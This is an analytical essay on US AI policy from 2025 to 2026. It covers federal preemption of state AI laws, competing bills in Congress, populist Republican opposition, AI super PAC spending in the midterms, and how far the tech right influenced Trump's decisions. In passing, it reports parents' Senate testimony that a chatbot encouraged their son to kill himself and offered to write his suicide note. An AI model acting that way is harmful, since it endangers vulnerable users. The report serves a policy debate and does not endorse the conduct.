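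None of this affects startups much, because nearly all of them are exempt from the three laws' main duties. The complaint is fairer about laws on how businesses use AI, which can reach small companies. Colorado's original law required a long list of records, and the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, disliked it enough to support federal preemption to get rid of it.

### The case for one national standard

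A better argument for a national standard than reducing paperwork is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Developers would not train a separate model for one state, so in practice the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone, including people in Texas who never voted for its legislators. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, put this more simply when he said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025).

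The federal government is also better placed to judge the most serious dangers. Unlike a state attorney general, it has classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and it has the scientists to test whether a model could help those hackers or programmes. An engineered pathogen or a stolen model would immediately be a national problem, and a company dealing with one should probably not have to brief three state governments separately.

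Someone who wants strict safety rules can accept all of this. California's legislature accepted part of it in SB 53, which lets the state treat compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule as compliance with its own.

Congress could remove state AI rules without writing any of its own. According to the Center for American Progress, preemption normally replaces state law with federal law, whereas a moratorium only stops the states from acting and requires no federal standard. Bullock complains that supporters of preemption often call it a "federal framework" because a framework is more popular than blocking state laws.

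Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued Character.AI after her son's death, called the 2025 moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). This was somewhat exaggerated, because the House text left general laws in place and a product-liability case like hers could probably have continued. She was nearly right about frontier models, because SB 53 and its successors would have been unenforceable until July 2035 and no federal law would have replaced them. Anthropic announced Mythos nine months into what would have been the moratorium.

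A pause on state laws would remove much of the pressure on Congress to write a federal law, though supporters could answer that it would also give Congress time to write a proper one. Companies that dislike state laws have a reason to accept federal rules that would replace them. They would lose that reason if Congress suspended the state laws without imposing federal rules in exchange.

### The bills in Congress

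The terms on offer have changed a great deal since 2025:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Ten-year pause in states that take the new broadband money | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June 2025 | Five-year pause with exemptions, also tied to broadband money | None |
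| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of the leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides state AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

The White House published its own outline for a law in spring 2026. According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, the law would let states keep their zoning powers and control their own use of AI, but stop them from acting against the national strategy for "global AI dominance". Blackburn had already released a draft covering consumer safety, children, platforms' liability and intellectual property, which MultiState describes as the first full text of a federal AI framework that Congress could consider.

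The 269-page House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its freeze on state laws is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development, so it would probably stop SB 53 but leave in place many laws on how AI is used. The draft's audit requirements would make it stricter than any state law so far, since Illinois requires only one audit a year.

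Although Trahan supported the draft, other House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

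The Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe the public a duty of care and the government to be able to stop the release of an unsafe model. This would be a bad deal for Sacks, who warned of "a DMV for AI", because he would get rid of the state laws by accepting something close to the federal approval system he fears most.

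In 2025, the tech right might well have won seven Democratic senators by accepting a modest transparency law like SB 53, which would have given companies a single, light standard. But Congress would probably have reopened any such deal because of Mythos and the break-ins of 2026.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). It counts 55 Democratic seats in the new Senate, five short of the 60 needed to end debate, so a federal law that replaces the state ones will need Republican votes. It will also need Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto.

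## Opposition on the right and spending on elections

A federal AI law would need votes from some Republicans who distrust the people who wrote Trump's AI policy. The national populists in Trump's coalition are suspicious of large technology companies and often favour rules on AI. The best known are Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the *War Room* podcast, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who represented a Georgia district in Congress until January 2026. Marsha Blackburn shares many of their complaints. They helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

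### The populist case

The most effective argument from opponents on the right is about children. Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Paxton heard about the moratorium just after her legislature had passed AI laws to protect children. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it could not have responded until 2027. Paxton said she wanted light regulation, but also that "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy told a Senate hearing that a chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself and offered to write his suicide note. Andreessen's reasons for dismissing AI doom don't apply to this complaint, because it concerns a product companies already sell.

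Populists also worry about jobs. They think Washington failed to protect American workers from imports and immigration, and they see AI as a similar threat. In November 2025 Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Mark Warner, proposed making large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Immigration also divides the two camps, because technology companies hire many foreign engineers on H-1B visas. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Sriram Krishnan's appointment before Trump took office. Trump later raised the fee for these visas to $100,000, but Woolf reports that this did not satisfy the critics.

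Some of the opposition is religious. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Their view is far from that of Beff Jezos, who does not mind whether intelligence stays biological. But not all religious conservatives want AI to slow down. In May 2025, a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted it to accelerate "responsibly".

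Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, says some Republicans are still angry about this, and that a growing number of conservatives doubt the benefits of technological innovation altogether. Musk earned some forgiveness by buying Twitter and restoring Trump's account. But the moratorium would also have helped Meta and Google, which own Facebook and YouTube, and senators who thought those companies had silenced a president had little reason to free them from state law.

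Greene voted for the House budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, which she later opposed as "a violation of state rights".

A few populists also accept the existential-risk framing. Bannon signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. A month earlier, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them, a stricter requirement than any Biden had sought. The bill lists loss of control among the dangers.

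### Where populists and AI safety groups differ

AI safety groups mostly worry about the few most capable models, and many of their members are otherwise keen on technology. A populist could object to an AI that these groups considered perfectly safe, for reasons that tests for bioweapons or hacking would not address. Hawley would still object if a company built a completely obedient model that replaced every truck driver in Missouri. Jeff Grenell, a pastor, would also still object. He told Woolf that he lets his theology students use AI for the outline of a sermon but not for the manuscript.

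Conservative populists and AI safety advocates still cooperate when they want the same thing. Bipartisan groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the moratorium alongside Hawley and Bannon. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before companies release them. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, but many safety researchers would have signed it.

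The letter had little immediate effect. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each called Trump the same week to object to the draft order on model testing, and that he put off signing it. Musk's call is some evidence against counting him among the coalition's worriers, since the draft proposed only voluntary tests.

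### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Republican voters seem closer to Bannon than to Sacks on AI regulation. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Most Republicans (79 per cent) and Democrats (88 per cent) chose to keep the rules.

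On 22 May 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a newer poll, which covered only Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns against existential risk from AI, and Kahn gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. The second result is also less impressive than it sounds, because few people would say that a company should be free to release something that threatens national security. It would be more useful to know whether these voters would still want the government to have this power if it delayed every new model by three months.

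Gallup's question is better because it mentions a trade-off, but neither poll measures how much people care about the issue. A voter can favour AI rules and still choose a candidate entirely on grocery prices, so a politician can ignore these polls without losing that person's vote.

### How the tech right answers

Sacks replied to the populists in December 2025, in a post on X about what he called the four Cs: child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He wrote that federal preemption would leave general state laws protecting children in force and would not force any town to accept a data centre. He argued that creators had nothing to lose because copyright was already a federal matter. The real threat of censorship, he said, came from Democratic states that would force their ideas into AI models, and only the federal government could stop them.

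The last point is shrewd because it gives people who remember 2021 a reason to want preemption. The first is weaker because his assurance covered only general laws, and Paxton cared most about state laws written specifically for chatbots that befriend children.

Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that people have always feared machines would cause mass unemployment and have always been wrong, because higher productivity lowers prices and creates demand for other work. This is a respectable argument about the whole economy in the long run, but it is little help to an individual worker such as a 55-year-old truck driver.

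Conservatives might find Sacks's case against the May 2026 draft more persuasive. According to Kahn, who cites Politico, Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make the testing compulsory. Populists who want a federal agency to approve AI models have to consider who will run that agency after the next election.

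### Leicht's proposed deal

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the tech right has chosen the wrong enemy. His *The Devil You Know* supports a bargain that Dean Ball proposed after leaving the White House. Congress would override state AI laws, as the tech right wants, and in return place safety rules on frontier developers.

He argues that the tech right's position is weak because it brings Trump expertise, business connections and money but hardly any voters, whereas the Christian right brings millions in states that Republicans need. A group with so few voters gets its way on subjects that nobody else cares about. Crypto is one, and AI used to be. As AI begins to affect jobs, children and electricity bills, the tech right will have to fight groups that do have voters.

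This also explains why Sacks attacks effective altruists far more often than he attacks populists, although the populists are much more hostile to technology. Leicht's answer is that there are "no effective altruists in the GOP". Sacks can insult them without offending any Republican senators, but he could not say the same things about parents worried about chatbots.

Leicht advises safety advocates not to help bring down the tech right. He expects populists to take its place, and thinks they understand the technology less well, would spread its benefits more slowly, and might lose interest in frontier safety once they had to govern. He adds that a divided Republican coalition gives outsiders room to bargain. He doubts that removing Sacks would restore tighter limits on chip sales to China, since Nvidia's influence no longer depends on him.

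The diagnosis is convincing, but the deal has two problems. First, populists would lose state laws on children and jobs and gain rules about a danger that most of them consider secondary, so Hawley and Blackburn would probably fight it. Second, the bill would preempt state laws the day the president signed it, while the safety rules would depend on an agency that a later administration could underfund. CAISI's $10 million budget suggests this would be easy. Safety advocates would need something like an automatic end to preemption if the government stopped enforcing the rules.

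Neither side took Leicht's advice. They spent the next year, and a great deal of money, fighting each other in elections.

### The election committees

Most of that money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its biggest donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Joe Lonsdale also donated, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The network favors light regulation and a single national standard. It supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big,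 and Republicans through another, American Mission.

It copied its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's committee. As *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it, a group raises enough money that politicians notice, spends heavily against a few candidates who favour regulation, and gives to friends in both parties. Its ads need not mention the industry. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online ad campaigns. A Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

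Leicht had doubted that Fairshake's method would work for AI. He argued that Fairshake frightened politicians easily because few voters care about crypto, so politicians could give in and lose no support. Many voters do care about AI, and a candidate can boast of being Big Tech's target. Leicht also expected other donors to spend on the opposite side.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later, also with a committee for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit spend none of it on elections. That condition restricts less than it seems to, since money for lobbying and research can free other donors' money for campaigns. By late June 2026 the safety side had spent more than its opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to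 figures from the publication Transformer that Fortune (2026) cites.

Basu reports that Sacks gave his blessing to another operation, with a budget of more than $100 million, to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. Much of that money is hard to trace in congressional races. The writer Molly White, whose website tracks political money from crypto and AI, counts $79 million in spending on House and Senate races by all the AI super PACs together. The rest may have gone to state races or to advertising that White does not count, or it may not have been spent.

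### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a former computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act. He was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, which is so Democratic that the June 2026 primary would effectively decide the seat. Newsday (2026) reported his complaint that the group's spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, which was presumably its purpose.

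Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores had 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

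The $8.1 million of hostile advertising could have made the difference in a race with a four-point gap. But Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. More AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him, and these effects can't be separated in a single race.

The policy gain was small, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that later candidates would abandon such positions out of fear. The industry may have learned more from the race than politicians did. Sledge found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, about two-fifths of it into this one contest, and then avoided close races. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general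 elections.

### The results in November

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). The table shows how the two AI networks did in seven of the closer races. Its figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

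| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with a pro-data-centre committee | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
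| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, over an independent |

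Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but the table shows that party alone accounts for the results in the six races that had a Democratic candidate, whatever the candidates thought about AI regulation. Both networks lost every time they backed a Republican against a Democrat, and won whenever they were on the Democrat's side. In Nebraska, where no Democrat ran, Public First's Republican beat an independent. Other rich donors also suffered losses. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, notes that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his own race in Ohio.

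The AI committees' $79 million was also a small share of outside spending on the midterms. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts the total for House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so the AI committees accounted for about 2 per cent.

### What win rates can show

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so it could easily claim a high success rate. Such a figure can be misleading, as Fairshake's record shows. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races that were already decided from the rest and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

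Suppose a committee backs the same 74 favourites and chooses its side in the other 18 by tossing a coin. It should win about

74 + 9 = 83 of 92 races, or 90 per cent.

So a committee with no influence and no political judgment would do almost as well as Fairshake. Weighting results by money spent gives a more accurate picture, because committees spend most where they are least sure of winning. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The pattern was similar in the primaries. Crypto and AI committees together got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but only 72 per cent of their money was spent on the winning side, according to White's *Election results*.

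The losses are about as hard to interpret. A committee that loses three close races in a Democratic landslide may still have gained its candidates a point or two. Measuring that effect would require comparing the results with forecasts made before the spending began, across many more than seven races. Committees also spend on safe seats to gain influence, which election results don't measure. A grateful member of Congress may return a phone call or quietly drop a bill.

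Deterrence is easier to check, at least roughly, because frightened candidates would avoid the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and welcomed this finding, and many of the ads were about data centres and the cost of living rather than frontier models. Even so, candidates were not afraid to raise the subject. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and an ad in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. In those races the money itself became a line of attack, as Leicht had warned.

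Sam Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's September accord into law (Spicer, 2026).

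## How far the coalition caused the change

The tech right did badly in the 2026 elections, but by then the White House had given it much of what it wanted. This does not prove that the tech right caused those decisions, since other groups wanted similar policies, in some cases before Musk or Andreessen had endorsed Trump.

### Other explanations

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Trump is a Republican who wanted to undo Biden's work. He revoked the AI order along with 77 other Biden documents, for stated reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Republicans also had an ordinary objection to the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) that Biden had acted alone instead of working with Congress, and had thereby ended the bipartisan momentum for a law.

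Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the change. In his first term Trump told agencies to protect civil liberties and privacy when they used AI, and Fortune (2024) notes that his policies carried over into Biden's administration. Republican voters were not demanding a repeal of Biden's AI order either. Ipsos found in autumn 2023 that more than 70 per cent of them, like Democrats, supported many of its measures, including safety tests for AI.

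Lobbying by large technology companies is another possible cause of the change. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have spent about $278 million on federal lobbying since 2020. That total covers lobbying on every subject, and only about a fifth of the bills that eight leading AI companies lobbied on in 2024 mentioned AI or a related term in their titles. Still, these companies had experienced lobbyists in Washington long before Sacks worked there.

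Fear of China was also changing policy before Trump returned. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to an October 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wanted heavy investment in AI to keep America ahead. Fear of China explains the enthusiasm for data centres and power stations quite well, but it is a poor explanation for selling Nvidia chips to China.

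Governments abroad were losing interest in AI safety too. ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* describes a British plan that promised more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks. Britain's Labour government published the plan a week before Trump took office, and a16z did not force it to. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a planned law on liability for AI. This is weaker evidence of an independent shift, because the AI Now Institute thinks Trump's return was one of the causes, and the EU kept its much larger AI Act.

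### Which decisions help to tell the explanations apart

These explanations could all be partly true. A decision is good evidence of the coalition's influence only if Trump probably would not have made it without the coalition.

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the coalition had a large influence on Trump's AI policy. Suppose also that he was 98 per cent likely to repeal Biden's order if it did, and 95 per cent likely if it did not. After learning of the repeal, you should put the chance of a large influence at

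0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95) = 51 per cent.

Now take something stranger, such as a president calling off the signing of a finished order a few hours beforehand. If that had a 40 per cent chance of happening with a large influence and a 10 per cent chance without it, the answer is

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10) = 80 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but they show why a small victory can be much better evidence than a big one.

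| Decision | What the tech right asked for | What it got | Who else wanted it | Direct evidence of its intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Repeal | Repeal | Trump and his party | Weak: Andreessen and Horowitz discussed the proposals with Trump, but he had promised repeal in 2023 |
| Renaming of AISI, June 2025 | Less emphasis on safety, but no known request for a new name | A new name, while testing continued | Lutnick | None public |
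| Action Plan, July 2025 | Light regulation, open-weight models and pressure on states | All three, plus safety research and model testing | Large technology companies, for most of it | Strong: Sacks signed it, and Krishnan and Ball worked on it |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | A long pause in state AI laws | Nothing | Microsoft, Meta and Republican leaders in Congress | Fairly strong: Sacks and Kratsios supported it |
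| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Federal rules that override state ones | Lawsuits, funding threats and a proposal for Congress | Cruz and large technology companies | Strong: Trump gave Sacks a role in every main part |
| Model-testing order, June 2026 | No order, or a much shorter review | 30 days of government access instead of 90 | Zuckerberg and other industry leaders | Strong: reporters described calls to Trump from Sacks and Musk |

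### The repeal and the renaming of AISI

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order, according to The Washington Times (2024). That was seven months before Andreessen, Horowitz and Musk endorsed him. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Horowitz read that passage aloud on the podcast where he announced his support, and said "that sounds like a good plan to me". He also said that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. So they had access to Trump, but he did not need them to give him the idea.

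The investors may have influenced Trump's reasons for repealing Biden's AI order. In Iowa, Trump promised both to repeal the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform still mentioned free speech, but its first objection was that the order "hinders AI Innovation". The investors had been saying this since 2023, but Republicans say the same about most regulation, so the similarity is weak evidence at best.

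The renaming of AISI is even weaker evidence of the coalition's influence, because nobody has published a request for it from Sacks or a16z. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Two very different governments made similar changes, so the tech right probably isn't needed to explain the American one.

### The draft order of July 2024

Trump's allies were already writing an AI order for him on 16 July 2024, the day Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for him. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), published that day, describes a draft that would have started a series of large military AI projects, ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign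 adversaries.

An anonymous source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute had worked on the draft plan. Ordinary Trump Republicans ran that think tank, including Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser, and other officials from his first term. The plan seems to suit the tech right, and the newspaper noted that it could benefit military contractors such as Palantir, but that does not show that the tech right wrote it.

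Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* attributed the draft to the institute itself. An institute spokeswoman denied that the draft was an official position, and the campaign only repeated an old statement that nothing was policy unless Trump or his authorised staff announced it.

Trump's January 2025 order included a review of Biden's AI policies, but it did not create industry-led testing agencies, and AISI stayed in the Commerce Department. The draft is therefore good evidence that Trump's side had a plan to deregulate before most of the tech right joined it, but poor evidence that investors wrote the policy that followed.

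### Whose requests reached the Action Plan

The public comments on the Action Plan offer a rare chance to compare what people asked for with what they got. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, studied all 10,068 comments that the White House published. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, sort the comments by type of sender and assign each one up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". They also used it to filter out 485 comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague. The rest came from

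- large technology companies (16 comments);
- smaller technology companies and venture capital firms (249);
- everyone else, including individuals, universities, charities and trade groups (9,318).

In a trial comparison, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assigned the same sender type about 99 per cent of the time and the same outlook about 85 per cent. The outlook labels are rather rough, since both models can be wrong even when their labels match. The researchers' close reading of 45 submissions, four of them from venture firms and their trade association, is more useful here.

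The paper found that venture investors were the most hostile to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" instead of making developers follow rules in advance. Another firm, True Ventures, called compulsory assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". Microsoft and IBM were more open to voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted the government to keep AISI and to require safety tests if there was evidence that models threatened national security.

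OpenAI, Google and Meta joined the venture firms in asking for federal law to override state AI laws. The plan threatened the funding of states with burdensome rules, which pleased both groups, so its text does not show which of them was more persuasive.

Carvão and colleagues finished in June 2025, a month before the plan came out, so they could not check whose requests succeeded. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. It found that the plan met popular requests for AI training, data centres, more electricity and cooperation between government and business. The plan left out three other common requests, for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses. It also prioritised opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had stressed. That idea almost certainly came from inside the administration,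 where Sacks and many other conservatives disliked what they saw as left-wing bias in AI models.

Dinesh found closer matches with large companies. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan tells officials to explore one. OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan includes those too. Dinesh argues that these similarities cannot be coincidental, partly because the law requires agencies to consider public comments. But that requirement applies to binding rules, and the plan is not binding. Another company could also have suggested the same things. Still, the nationwide permit is so specific that somebody in the White House probably took the idea from the industry. This is evidence of influence by Meta or its allies rather than by venture investors.

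The source of the passage on open-weight models is harder to identify. Dinesh credits Meta, mistakenly claiming that no other leading AI company discussed the subject. Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI's comment that America needs both open and closed models. Andreessen's firm had also defended open models for years, and Sacks signed the plan. His influence is quite plausible, although Biden's Commerce Department had already advised against restricting such models.

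The venture capital firm True Ventures proposed both a centre where companies could share warnings about threats to AI systems and a law to limit developers' liability. The plan includes such a centre but not the limit on liability, which would have needed Congress. Of the requests that seem most particular to venture capital, only this security measure succeeded.

The directors of the AI Now Institute said the plan was "written by Big Tech interests", according to Tech Brew (2025). One of them, Sarah Myers West, gave Tech Policy Press a more mixed list of authors: Sacks; Kratsios, who had worked at the AI company Scale AI; and Russell Vought, who was responsible for Project 2025, a conservative blueprint for Trump's second term. Vought would have wanted to cut regulation even without Silicon Valley's influence.

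The critics have stronger evidence about who benefited. Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* judged that the main AI companies got nearly everything they had requested except copyright exemptions. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the plan, and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns and gave less space to individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives. But this comparison doesn't show whether the plan adopted the policies that companies wanted, because two companies that want opposite policies on chip exports would still be writing about the same topic.

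The AI Action Plan also included some of the ideas of the accelerationists' opponents. It kept model testing, as Anthropic had asked, and Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* called the plan "surprisingly encouraging" compared with the "regulatory apocalypse" many had feared.

### The cut from 90 days to 30

Trump's decision on 21 May 2026 to call off the signing of the model-testing order, hours before the ceremony was due to start, is much better evidence of influence. Trump's party, China's progress in catching up and foreign governments' views on safety had not suddenly changed, so they cannot explain the timing, but calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg that week can.

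Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and could let China catch up. Trump gave reporters much the same reason. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so it is not completely certain who said what. Zuckerberg also took part in them, so the investors' influence can't be completely separated from that of the large companies.

The victory changed the order only slightly. In a memo, the lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June and found only two notable differences: a shorter review and a formal role for the commerce secretary. Some industry officials had wanted the review limited to 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, called the result a "minor win" for Sacks. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump still signed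 practically the same document.

Sacks could probably change the president's mind about a number, but he could not stop the president from bringing back pre-release testing after Claude Mythos alarmed the Treasury and the banks.

### Access without votes

The tech right did best where Trump could act alone. Only Congress could block state AI laws outright, and it refused twice in 2025 although Republicans controlled both chambers. Access to Trump gives the tech right little influence over a senator who is hearing from an angry governor and the parents of children harmed by chatbots.

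These defeats are also evidence that lobbying by large companies does not explain everything. Those companies badly wanted the moratorium, but their money and experience were not enough to get it passed either.

Trump's December 2025 order was a substitute for the law that Congress would not pass. Sacks and a16z had considerable influence on the order, but it left every state law in force. Without Sacks, Trump might still have signed a similar, though probably less ambitious, order, since the large companies wanted one and the Action Plan had already proposed using federal money against state laws.

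A president's officials can reverse what he grants by executive action, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Sacks objected publicly and could still call Trump, but only Congress could have removed the department's export control powers.
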